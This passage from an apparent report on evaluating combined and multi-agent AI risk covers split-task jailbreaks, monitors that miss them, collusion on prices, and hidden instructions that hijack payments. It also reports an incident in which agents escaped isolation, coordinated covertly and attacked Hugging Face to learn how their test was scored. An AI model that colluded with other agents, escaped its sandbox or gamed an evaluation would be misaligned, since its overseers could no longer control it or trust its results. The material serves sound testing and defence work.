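In the invoice case, F, W and N succeeded 0, 3 and 2 times in 100 on their own, and 40 times together. Suppose that splitting the work raises the solo results to 2, 4 and 4 (again, illustrative figures). Each model would still meet the regulator's limit of fewer than five successes. The interaction risk would then be 40 − (2 + 4 + 4) = 30, compared with 35 under the simpler test.

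Brown and colleagues use a slightly different measure, misuse uplift, which is the success rate of the attack minus that of the weak model alone. It suits their attacker, who already has the weak model and wants to know what a guarded one would add. It doesn't subtract the success rate the guarded model would have had under a jailbreak, so a tester who uses it should report that rate as well.

If N will stay behind an API, the developer should run the combination twice, first with N's safeguards off and then with them on. The safeguards will probably help less than the developer hopes if they examine one request at a time. Even after Brown and colleagues trained Llama Guard, a filter model, on examples of the attacks, it scored 0.76 on the pieces of split tasks, against 0.89 on jailbreaks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor that kept each user's most suspicious requests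 and judged them together reached 0.86 when it used a larger model, although attackers who hid those requests among many harmless ones could still cause many false alarms.

That monitor works only if the provider can connect all of a user's requests. *TwinGate* (2026) proposes a monitor for traffic that can't be traced to an account, and reports that it does much better than earlier defences. But any monitor on N covers only the part of the task that N does. If N's weights are public, only the test run with the safeguards off counts.

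Most of these experiments concern models that answer questions or write code. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents a benchmark for agents, made up of harmful tasks that an agent can carry out as a series of individually harmless steps. N's developer would do better to start from this benchmark than from a list of questions, but would still have to divide the steps among several systems.

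### How a test goes wrong

The tester may pick the wrong partner models. Someone who tried Opus only with Llama 2 13B in 2024 would have reported a success rate of 4%, although Opus with a larger Llama 2 model reached 43%. If results vary widely between partners, the tester has probably not yet tried the most dangerous one.

Another mistake is weak elicitation, where the tester gets less out of the models than they can do. The records will show many refusals and half-finished attempts, or a success rate that is still climbing when the budget runs out. Brown and colleagues raised the success rate with OpenAI's o3 from 52% to 69% by training the small model to divide tasks better and letting it use more steps. AISI says its own set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

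A tester can guard against this by including only tasks that some capable model can do without refusing. Otherwise a score of zero may mean that the task was impossible. The tester must also put equal effort into each run, because a team that spends a week on the combination and an afternoon on the solo attempts will find a gain even if the combination adds nothing. In the biology test, every attack was allowed twelve calls to the strong model per task.

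The judge may also be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared the verdicts of four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from attacks on four open-weight models. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample contained only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so these were hard cases, and the judges would presumably do better on ordinary ones. Their accuracy also depended on which model produced the output, which matters more for a comparison. On answers to plain harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for a Llama model and 58% for one of Google's Gemma models.

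Jones and colleagues argued that a judge's lack of skill would affect single models and combinations about equally. That argument is less convincing if the judge's accuracy depends on who wrote the code, because in their main experiment the programs from combinations were edited versions of Claude's code and the programs from single models were not. Judge error is still unlikely to explain a gain of 39 points, but it could easily explain a gain of 6.

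People can detect this error by checking a sample from each kind of run separately. Suppose the judge flags 50 of 100 results from the combination and 10 of 100 from a single model, and people confirm 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. The corrected figures are 40 and 4. In one case in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that had looked strongest was the weakest after this correction. The checkers should also read some of the unflagged results, because the correction doesn't account for successes that the judge missed. Adding more judges doesn't replace human checking, because on some tasks in that study the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

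For some tasks, the tester doesn't need a judge. For example, N's developer could set up a mock firm with a simulated bookkeeper, let the three models send their invoices, and count how many the bookkeeper pays.

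## Testing agents that will meet other agents

In the mock firm, one fraudster uses all three models, and the bookkeeper is part of the test equipment. In real use, the bookkeeper may be an agent running on another company's model, for an owner who wants to pay as late as possible. N and the bookkeeper will respond to each other's messages, so the tester can't write out the steps in advance. The exchange can also go wrong without anybody intending harm.

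### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts such failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. For example, two of a hospital's agents might each leave it to the other to order blood for an operation. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate and get a worse result than they could have, like the shopper's and the shop's agents that trade offers all night. In collusion, agents cooperate where they ought to compete, which usually harms someone else.

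A test therefore can't reward agents for every agreement they reach. It should reward two delivery agents for agreeing on who uses the loading bay, but not two competing sellers' pricing agents for agreeing on a price.

Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors, which are conditions that make these failures more likely. The table gives examples of how they apply to N.

| Risk factor | What it could look like when N handles a firm's invoices |
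|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | The supplier's agent has the delivery record and N does not |
| Network effects | One wrong bank number passes from N to every firm that copies its supplier list |
| Selection pressures | Firms keep whichever agent collects money fastest, including one that bullies |
| Destabilising dynamics | Two agents answer each reminder with a sharper one, hundreds of times an hour |
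| Commitment and trust | N offers to pay on Friday, but the other agent has no reason to rely on it |
| Emergent agency | A group of agents can do something that no member could do alone |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker reaches N through an agent that N already deals with |

Some failures have more to do with competence than with goals. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six failure modes, several of which can occur even when all the agents work for the same organisation. Agents may lose information as they pass it on, make wrong assumptions about what another agent knows, or endorse each other's mistakes without checking. The last of these could undermine a plan to make N safer by having a second agent review its work.

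### Who controls the other agents

How much a tester can learn depends on who controls the other agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings by the minimum set of rules that binds every agent in an interaction.

Testing is simplest when one company owns all the agents. One agent might register a new employee, another open the computer accounts and a third set up the pay. The company can rehearse the whole process with the real agents, read every message and switch anything off. It can also plant an error, such as a wrong start date, and see whether any agent catches it before the first payday.

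Even when a system has a single owner, that owner may not see what every component does. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an imaginary support chatbot for employees. Someone writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", a database adds recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes the response. A passing complaint becomes a formal report, although each component worked as intended. Different companies may control these components, and each usually sees only its own. A tester who records only the final answer will know that something went wrong but not which component to repair.

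When several organisations run their own agents under common rules on a shared platform, such as an online marketplace, the platform's operator is in the best position to test them. It could build a copy of the market, ask every participant to submit its agent, and refuse entry to agents that fail. A single participant can test its agent only against stand-ins for the others' agents or in whatever practice environment the operator provides. Participants also have a reason not to disclose their agents' weaknesses, since a competitor could exploit them.

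Agents on the open internet have no common operator or rules. Reid and colleagues expect them to distrust each other unless they can verify something about each other. N's developer can test how N behaves towards unfamiliar agents invented for the test, including hostile ones. For example, the developer can check that N treats a sentence in an incoming invoice as information and never as an order. But the developer can't gather the agents N will meet after release, many of which don't exist yet.

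According to Reid and colleagues, an organisation enters one of these settings through its own deployment decisions. In N's case, the developer's customers make those decisions. One customer may confine N to its accounts department while another gives it a mailbox and a payment card. The developer has to test N for use on the open internet unless contract terms or technical limits prevent that use. Technical limits won't hold if N's weights are public.

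Contact between agents is still fairly rare. Reid and colleagues spoke to some industry representatives, from firms such as online marketplaces, insurers and start-ups that supply agents. They found that, in mid-2026, organisations seldom connected agents to each other deliberately, apart from coding systems that start several helpers at once. Customer service agents mostly had narrow jobs, often with only one agent active at a time. However, private individuals had begun to send their own agents, such as OpenClaw, to companies' customer services. The first unfamiliar agents N meets may well be of this kind, which no risk department has approved.

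### Experiments with markets, prices and spreading instructions

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents. Each customer's agent received a request, searched the market, wrote to businesses, compared their offers and bought from one business. The researchers set the customers' preferences and the businesses' prices, so they could calculate how good each purchase was.

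The strongest models came close to the best possible result, but only when the search gave them good options. All the models tended to accept the first offer that arrived, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Some of the simulated businesses also tried to manipulate the customers' agents. When these businesses hid instructions in their messages, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models sent all payments to them, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted.

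A tester could find the preference for early offers by giving a single agent the same offers in a different order. The simulated market shows how much harm the preference does when hundreds of sellers compete for attention. Real sellers would tune their agents for speed in response, which sellers in the simulation could not do.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents run competing firms for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw past prices and its own results, wrote notes for later and set a new price. The agents couldn't send each other messages, and nobody had told them to collude, but they still settled on prices above the competitive level. The wording of their instructions made a large difference. Agents charged less when they were reminded that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. The researchers traced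 part of the effect to the agents' written concern about starting a price war.

A solo test would have missed this, because an agent with no competitor is supposed to charge what the market will bear. The experiment also suggests a simple measure for similar tests. If competition would lead to a price of €10 and a single owner of both firms would charge €16, an observed price of €13 is halfway to full collusion:

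(13 − 10) / (16 − 10) = 0.5

(These prices are illustrative.) A tester can calculate this only in a market simple enough for both limits to be known, and few real markets are that simple.

The third experiment studied how harmful content spreads between agents. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents, all running on the open model LLaVA-1.5. The agents chatted in random pairs, and in each chat one agent picked a picture from its memory and sent it to the other. The researchers put one altered picture into one agent's memory. The alteration made agents likely to pick that picture and also made them produce harmful output. Nearly all the agents were soon affected, without any further action by the researchers.

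The researchers described the spread with a short equation. Suppose p is the share of agents affected, β is the chance that an affected sender passes the problem on to an unaffected partner, and γ is the chance that an affected agent recovers in a given round. The share then changes in each round by about

βp(1 − p)/2 − γp

The formula divides by two because only one agent in each pair sends a picture. While the affected share p is small, it grows if β is greater than 2γ and shrinks if β is less than 2γ. With illustrative values of β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, p grows by about 30% a round at first. Raising γ to 0.5 would make the outbreak die out.

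A developer that can't afford to run a million agents can estimate β and γ from small groups, predict what should happen in a larger group, and then run the larger group a few times to check. The prediction will be less reliable for a real population, where agents don't meet at random and run on different models. For example, a picture designed to affect LLaVA might not affect another model.

All three experiments used models that are now old. Newer models may be better at resisting hidden instructions and at keeping prices high.

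### The Hugging Face incident

Something similar happened outside a simulation in July 2026, when OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a test of their hacking abilities. Each agent was meant to work in isolation. According to an investigation by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

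A test of a single agent might have revealed an attempt to escape its test environment, but it could not have shown whether other agents would use the same escape route, divide the work or persuade more agents to help. A tester could plant a message from an imaginary agent and see whether the real one follows it. This is worth doing, but the tester would have to guess what agents write to each other after thousands of exchanges.

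The agents could read each other's messages, so one agent's participation in the attack may have led to another's. The incident is therefore statistically closer to one observation of a group than to 1,200 observations of individuals, and it doesn't mean that each agent had a 58% chance of joining an attack. If the first few messages had been different, the number of agents that joined might have been 20 or 1,100.

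The incident is only partial evidence about what happens when agents from different developers meet. These agents all came from one developer and were probably trained similarly, which may have made it easier for them to understand and build on each other's work. They were also taking a test that asked them to hack. A supplier's agent and a customer's agent have different owners and less in common. They might cooperate less, or one might exploit the other's willingness to help, and we can't tell from this incident which would happen.

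When a tester runs many copies of an agent at once, the copies may form a group even if the test was designed to keep them apart. The tester should look for any place where one copy can leave something that another can read, and should check during the run that nothing is passing between them.

### When many services depend on the same model

Agents can also fail together without exchanging any messages. Suppose 1,000 services each fail on 1% of days, so that an average of 10 fail per day. If the failures are independent, the daily number stays near 10, and the chance that 30 or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million. But if all the services run on one model and fail only when it does, none fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day.

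The average is still 10 a day, and a test of any one service would find the same 1% failure rate in both cases. But a customer whose pharmacy can't process a prescription can usually go to another one, unless every pharmacy in town has the same problem.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. If n services each fail with probability p, and any two have a correlation of ρ between their failures, the variance of the number that fail on a day is

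np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 services and a 1% failure rate, the standard deviation of the number of failed services is about 3 when the correlation between failures (ρ) is 0, about 32 when ρ is 0.1, and about 99 when the services always fail together. Even a weak correlation therefore makes days when many services fail much more likely.

Reid and colleagues call such shared failures among agents built on similar models "monoculture collapse". In a later report, they contrast these agents with independently minded employees, among whom one clerk may misread a tax form but a colleague may read it correctly.

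Buying models from several developers does less to prevent shared errors than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. Two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of test questions. If they picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors across providers.

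Before using F to check N's work, someone needs to know how often F fails when N does. The 60% figure doesn't measure this, because it only compares the wrong answers two models give when both fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each model misreads 1% of invoices. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same invoice once in 10,000 cases. If F instead misreads half of the invoices that N misreads, this will happen once in 200. N's developer can easily measure this overlap by giving the same invoices to N and to each model in the reference set.

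Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from using tools and dealing with customers, so the overlap between models could be larger or smaller in real work. Two services with different models may also depend on the same hosting company or payment system, which a comparison of models alone would not reveal.

### How experts rank multi-agent risk

None of this settles how much of a limited testing budget should go to agents that meet other agents. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a Delphi study to ask 272 experts to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The study's definition of multi-agent risk covers conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses. Experts rated severity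 only for the risks they knew well, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risk, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks.

The experts did not place multi-agent risk among the five most severe risks or the five they most often chose as a top concern. They gave five other risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophe" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance, so ranking outside the top five does not mean that they considered multi-agent risk negligible. The researchers acknowledge that AI risk specialists may give higher probabilities than experienced forecasters would.

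One expert described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. That view is hard to express with the categories, because an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents would also count as a cyberattack. The experts answered between September and November 2025, before the Hugging Face incident.

Another survey, *Expert Survey* (2025), asked experts to score research areas by their importance multiplied by how much progress seemed possible. Work on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked highly. This is compatible with the first survey's finding, since a risk of middling severity may still be a good subject for research. Together, the findings give N's developer a reason to add other agents to its existing tests for cyberattacks and fraud, but not to drop those tests to pay for a separate programme.

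### A test plan for N

The plan below assumes that N will handle invoices and payments for small firms. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Partners | Agents in each run | Length of run | What the developer looks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | A scripted agent, another N, an agent built on F, an agent built on W | 2 | Up to 200 messages | Whether N stays within its owner's limits and the exchange ends |
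| Small market | A mixture of these | 20 | 300 rounds | Prices, misdirected payments and harm to outsiders |
| Large group | Mostly copies of N, with a few hostile agents | 1,000 | 300 rounds, or longer if the results are still changing | Whether errors and instructions spread or die out |
| Limited live use | Agents of firms that have agreed to take part | As many as take part | Four weeks | Whether the simulations predicted what happened |

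**Partners.** The developer should first test N against itself. This pairing will be common if N sells well, and it's the only one that needs no other company's permission or model. An agent built on W, with its refusals removed, can play the dishonest supplier. F is a reasonable stand-in for a capable, well-behaved agent that N hasn't met before. The scripted agent follows fixed rules, so it serves as the baseline. Suppose N makes a harmful payment in 2 of 100 runs with the scripted agent, and F does so in 3 of 100. If N and F together do so in 15 of 100, the interaction risk is 15 − (2 + 3) = 10 per 100 runs.

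**Number of runs.** The developer has to repeat the whole run, because the thousand agents in a single run are not independent tests, as the Hugging Face incident shows. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, it needs about 300 runs without a failure. This is easy for pairs, where 300 runs with each of four partners, at 200 messages a run, require 240,000 messages. In the large group, 300 runs of 300 rounds would require 90 million agent actions. Ten runs would be feasible, but even if none failed, they would rule out only a failure rate above about 26%. The developer should therefore use the smaller tests to measure how errors spread and the larger runs to check its predictions.

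A test run is too short if a measure is still changing when it ends. A price, for example, can drift upwards for a hundred rounds before anyone would call it collusion. Some runs should also include a change halfway through, such as a new supplier or an update to one of the models, because a stable group of agents may react badly to it.

The developer should measure results, such as money lost, invoices paid twice and deals never concluded. It should also count losses to people outside the exchange, because collusion between two agents can benefit both owners at their customers' expense. Other useful measures are the number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect, any contact through a route the developer hasn't approved, and the time from the first sign of trouble until every agent has stopped. The developer should keep all messages between agents, label each with its sender,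 have people read a sample, and treat any messages they can't explain as a finding.

The developer should change one thing at a time. It should run the same market with several ordinary versions of a customer's instructions, because the wording of instructions substantially affected prices in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. It can then vary the order in which offers arrive, or replace one honest partner with a dishonest one.

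Even a good simulation has limits. The same team usually builds both sides, so the simulated partners tend to reflect that team's assumptions about how a supplier behaves. Asking another team to build a few partners in secret would help. Agents may also behave differently if something reveals that the money isn't real. Once N is released, other companies will adjust their agents to get better deals from it, so the population of agents that the developer tested it against will no longer exist.

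For these reasons, Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations combine evidence from simulations, records of real use, comparisons with a baseline, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. They also recommend increasing exposure in stages. Their advice is for systems with one owner, but it applies even more to N, whose developer will know less about the agents it meets.

The tests themselves can cause harm. A thousand agents with internet access are a hazard to other people, so tests of large groups should run without it. Before the first run, the developer should also test that it can stop every agent.

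In the live stage, N could deal with the real agents of a few dozen firms, with each payment limited to €50 and a person approving anything unusual. This stage works only while the developer can still withdraw N, so it has to come before any release of the weights. It is likely to reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a supplier's agent that reads 3/11 as the eleventh of March and sends a reminder for a bill that isn't due until November.

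## Measuring added risk when other systems are already available

Some of the harm found in tests like these would happen without N. Fraudsters sent false invoices long before language models existed, and F and W already help them. Anyone deciding whether to release N needs to know how much harm it would add.

That difference is N's marginal risk. If S is the baseline (all the systems already available) and R is the expected harm over some period, then

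marginal risk of N = R(S with N) − R(S)

In the invoice case, the three models together succeeded 40 times in 100 attempts. Suppose that without N, F and W succeed 12 times in 100 (an illustrative figure, like the others in this case), with the fraudster sending the letters himself. N's marginal risk is then 40 − 12 = 28 successes per 100 attempts. N alone succeeded twice in 100 attempts, so the other 26 come from its interaction with the two models already available.

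A release's marginal risk is therefore the harm it would cause by itself plus the interaction risk between it and the baseline. A solo test measures only the first part. The total interaction risk in this case was 35, but 9 of that existed before N, because F and W together already did better than the sum of their solo results: 12 − (0 + 3) = 9.

### The case for comparing with what exists

The main argument for judging releases by marginal risk is that if W could already do everything N does, just as well and as cheaply, keeping N off the market would protect nobody and would deprive honest users of a useful model. Marginal risk is also often easier to measure. Nobody knows how to put a reliable number on the total risk of a rare disaster, but a tester can often tell which of two models helps an attacker more.

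*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to open weights and proposes six steps. The assessor names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The assessor then looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily new defences could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. The paper checks seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and finds six of them incomplete.

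They worked through two cases. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new models too. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake nude images of real people, because open models let people without editing skills make such images and no provider could stop them. The first finding dates from early 2024, and models have become much better at hacking since.

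The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took up the same idea in a 2024 report on open-weight models. The report's *Background* chapter says that considering marginal risk helps avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. In *Public Safety*, NTIA called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear, but thought help with phishing and similar deception might matter most in the near term. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time.

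Both works address whether to publish weights, so they compare open models with closed ones. NTIA doesn't count a risk as marginal if it arises equally from open and closed models. Under that definition, a closed model that helps a fraudster through ordinary API requests has no marginal risk, however much the fraudster gains from it. The formula above applies to any release, open or closed.

NTIA also noted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the model is out. Testing N with F and W before release reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. Even a perfect estimate of added risk wouldn't settle whether to release the model, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, because their method doesn't weigh the risks of opening a model against the benefits.

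### How the order of release changes the answer

In the insecure-code tests by Jones and colleagues, the success rates were 3.3% for Llama 2 70B, 0% for Claude 3 Opus, and 42.7% for the two together. If we use these rates as a measure of risk, the risk each model adds depends on which was available first.

| Order of release | Added by Opus | Added by Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama first, Opus second | 39.4 | 3.3 |
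| Opus first, Llama second | 0 | 42.7 |
| Average of both orders | 19.7 | 23.0 |

Llama 2 came out in 2023 and Claude 3 in 2024, so the 39.4 points of added risk count against Claude 3 Opus, although it nearly always refused malicious requests. If the same two models had been released in the opposite order, nearly all the risk would count against Llama 2.

The last row is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It averages what each participant adds over every possible order of arrival. With three models there are six orders. Suppose N and F together succeed 4 times in 100, and N and W 15 times (again, illustrative). N then adds 2 in the two orders where it comes first, 4 when it follows F alone, 12 when it follows W alone, and 28 in the two orders where it comes last:

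(2 + 2 + 4 + 12 + 28 + 28) / 6 = 12.7

The same calculation gives about 10 for F and 17 for W. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of models grows, because the tester needs a result for every combination, and 20 models have more than a million combinations.

The Shapley value is useful for deciding who should pay for damage or for better safeguards, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether to release N. If F and W have been released and will stay available, releasing N adds 28 successes per 100 attempts, and dividing responsibility more fairly won't reduce that. N's developer may reasonably object that it is bearing the consequences of other companies' decisions. F's developer can still change its filters, so a regulator could ask it for part of the remedy.

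The order of release has the opposite effect when models are interchangeable. If either of two models is enough for an attack, the first one released adds all the risk and the second adds none. A rule based only on marginal risk would therefore burden the first developer and allow all later ones to release their models.

### Why success rates are not harm

These calculations treat a success rate as if it were harm. A rough formula for the harm itself is

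expected harm = attempts × success rate × damage per success

The same 28-point increase in the success rate measured in a test can lead to different losses. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a month and each success costs the victim €2,000. Raising the success rate from 12% to 40% then raises monthly losses from €240,000 to €800,000. If N also saves fraudsters so much work that they make twice as many attempts, losses reach €1.6 million. If banks then delay first payments to new accounts, and this halves the damage per success, losses fall back to €800,000.

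An attacker may also be able to try again. With a success rate of 3.3%, 100 independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success, so the jump to 42.7% matters much less to a patient attacker. Repeated attempts are not always practical, however. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking puzzles. That may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter one who wants to stay unnoticed on a live network.

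A developer should therefore report the success rates with and without N, and separately state its assumptions about the number of attackers, the damage they do and the defences they face. Otherwise an outsider can't tell whether a low estimate of harm came from the test or from an optimistic guess about banks.

### How small increases accumulate

Suppose a regulator accepts any release that raises total risk by less than 5%, and ten releases in a row each raise it by 4%. All ten pass, but together they raise total risk by 48%, since 1.04 to the tenth power is 1.48. At the same pace, total risk would reach double its starting level by the eighteenth release.

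Poor measurement makes it easier for risk to rise gradually across releases. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several percentage points wide on some of their tests, so one developer after another can honestly find no clear difference between its model and the previous one. They warn that a series of open releases could push capabilities to dangerous levels without any clear jump. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call this a "boiling frog" effect in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*.

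One remedy is to keep the baseline at a fixed date. Williams and colleagues give the example of comparing a new model with those available in 2023. If the regulator in the example above allows a total rise of at most 20% since a fixed date, the fifth release exceeds the limit because it brings the total to almost 22%.

The fifth developer will complain that the first four used up the allowance, and developers who foresee this will hurry to release early. Blocking the fifth release also leaves the earlier 17% in place. A fixed baseline therefore works less well as an automatic ban on the next model than as a signal that all the available systems need stronger safeguards. It also becomes outdated. If banks have learned to catch false invoices since the chosen date, a comparison with that date mixes the banks' progress with the models' effects. The regulator still needs to compare against today's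 baseline to see what N itself would add.

### When the baseline is already too dangerous

If a region loses €10 million a year to invoice fraud and N would add €50,000, the increase of half a percent looks small mainly because existing losses are so large. A percentage limit also allows more added harm as existing losses grow, so a 4% limit allows €40,000 when losses are €1 million and €400,000 when they are €10 million.

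NTIA generally favoured comparing new systems with existing ones, but warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another. The usual answer is to set a maximum level of danger that no release may exceed, whatever else is available.

A ceiling on what N can do alone would miss the invoice fraud, because N succeeds only twice in 100 attempts. The ceiling has to apply to the 40 successes of the combination. But once the baseline reaches the ceiling by itself, the rule would block every new model, including a harmless one that translates recipes. It would be more sensible to keep judging releases by what they add, but to stop allowing small additions once the total passes the ceiling. This would still allow the recipe translator while blocking a model that makes the fraud slightly easier.

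A developer may argue that its model adds no risk, so blocking it can't reduce the total risk. This is a good argument if the existing dangerous systems are open models that nobody can recall, but a much weaker one if they are closed. Suppose a closed model, F, has a flaw that lets people extract instructions for an attack, and another developer wants to publish the weights of a model, N, that can provide the same instructions. N adds no risk on the day it is released. But if F's developer fixes the flaw a week later, N becomes the only source of those instructions, and its weights can't be recalled. The baseline for an irreversible release therefore shouldn't include flaws that another company can still fix.

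Tse and colleagues make the related point that comparisons on release day don't settle how much harm an open model will cause later, because people may train away its remaining protections.

### Comparison in the EU Code

The EU Code relaxes some outside-evaluation requirements for a new model that is no riskier than an existing one. The chapter drafted by Samwald and colleagues calls the existing model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". For each risk where the new model qualifies, its developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators before release and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. The developer must still decide whether the new model's risks are acceptable.

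A reference model has to meet three conditions. First, it must either have come onto the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. Second, the developer must know enough about it. A developer is presumed to know enough about its own models, and about others for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. N's developer could hardly use F as a reference model, because F's weights are private. W's weights are public, but if W lacks refusals, its risks might not be acceptable.

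N's developer must then foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen than with the reference, N must score no higher than the reference on relevant short benchmarks, and the two must have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer may ignore minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.

These conditions handle some combinations well. If N can use a mailbox and its reference can't, the difference might create a new way to cause harm, and N would not qualify even if its benchmark scores were lower. However, each comparison involves a single version of each model, so a developer could overlook an agent that is no stronger on its own but works much better with W. To catch this, the developer would have to write that scenario down and test it.

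The conditions do less to prevent small increases in risk from accumulating over a chain of models. They don't clearly prevent a model that qualified as similarly safe from becoming the reference for the next. Requiring the reference to have had its own independent evaluation would shorten the chain. The conditions offer some protection, because if a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped checks.

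The Code also has a form of absolute ceiling. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one the model hasn't reached, and to leave a safety margin. But each developer sets its own levels. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, so outsiders have little to check.

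Commitment 6 goes further for security by exempting a model from the duty to protect its weights from theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief has little to gain from stealing a worse model than he can get for free. Open models catch up quickly, so the exemption could apply to many closed models within a year of their release.

A stolen model that is inferior overall may still be the best one available for one step of a fraud. The exemption would be safer if it applied only to models that are inferior at every task that matters in the developer's written scenarios.

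### OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI applied both an absolute limit and a comparison with existing models. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could train the model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of biological, chemical or cyber capability, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

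Wallace and colleagues therefore tested what an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget in the millions of dollars could do with OpenAI's gpt-oss. They trained the model to stop refusing, then trained one version on biology with a web browser and another on hacking puzzles. The biology version beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's own biology tests, by a single point, and did worse on the rest. The hacking version scored below o3 on every hacking test. Since OpenAI had rated o3 below its High capability threshold, it concluded that gpt-oss was below the threshold too.

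The comparison with other open models was closer. The altered version of gpt-oss was generally the best open model at biology, and in outside tests it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing. But on most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. OpenAI decided the added risk was small.

Some of OpenAI's choices make its estimate of the added risk too high, and others make it too low. It gave the extra training to its own model but not to rival models, so it probably overstated the gap between them. It also used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking or splitting up requests. Few attackers would get that much, so comparing gpt-oss with that version understates what the release adds for most of them. The researchers also say that working with other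 models might have raised performance, but they did not test this.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the method itself relies on a moving target and on OpenAI's internal framework, without outside oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models without comparable evaluations. The objection about the moving target applies mainly to the comparison with open models, since OpenAI also required gpt-oss to stay below its High capability threshold. But the biology threshold also depends partly on a comparison, because it requires "meaningful counterfactual uplift" to novices. If that meant uplift beyond whatever novices can use at the time of each evaluation, each release would make the threshold harder to reach, so the threshold has to specify the date of the comparison.

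The objection about oversight is stronger. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran some of the tests, but OpenAI chose the limits and made the decision.

### Comparing safeguards with a rival's

Some companies compare a model with other available systems to decide how much protection it needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes company frameworks as most valuable when a model is more than an equally effective substitute for existing tools (*FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, 2025). Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. Several companies have since updated their frameworks.

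| Company | What its framework allowed or considered in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could adjust safeguards in a similar case if overall risk did not meaningfully rise, and would say so publicly |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security if public models with weaker security were not meaningfully different |
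| Meta | Whether its model would "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario |
| Microsoft | What its model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
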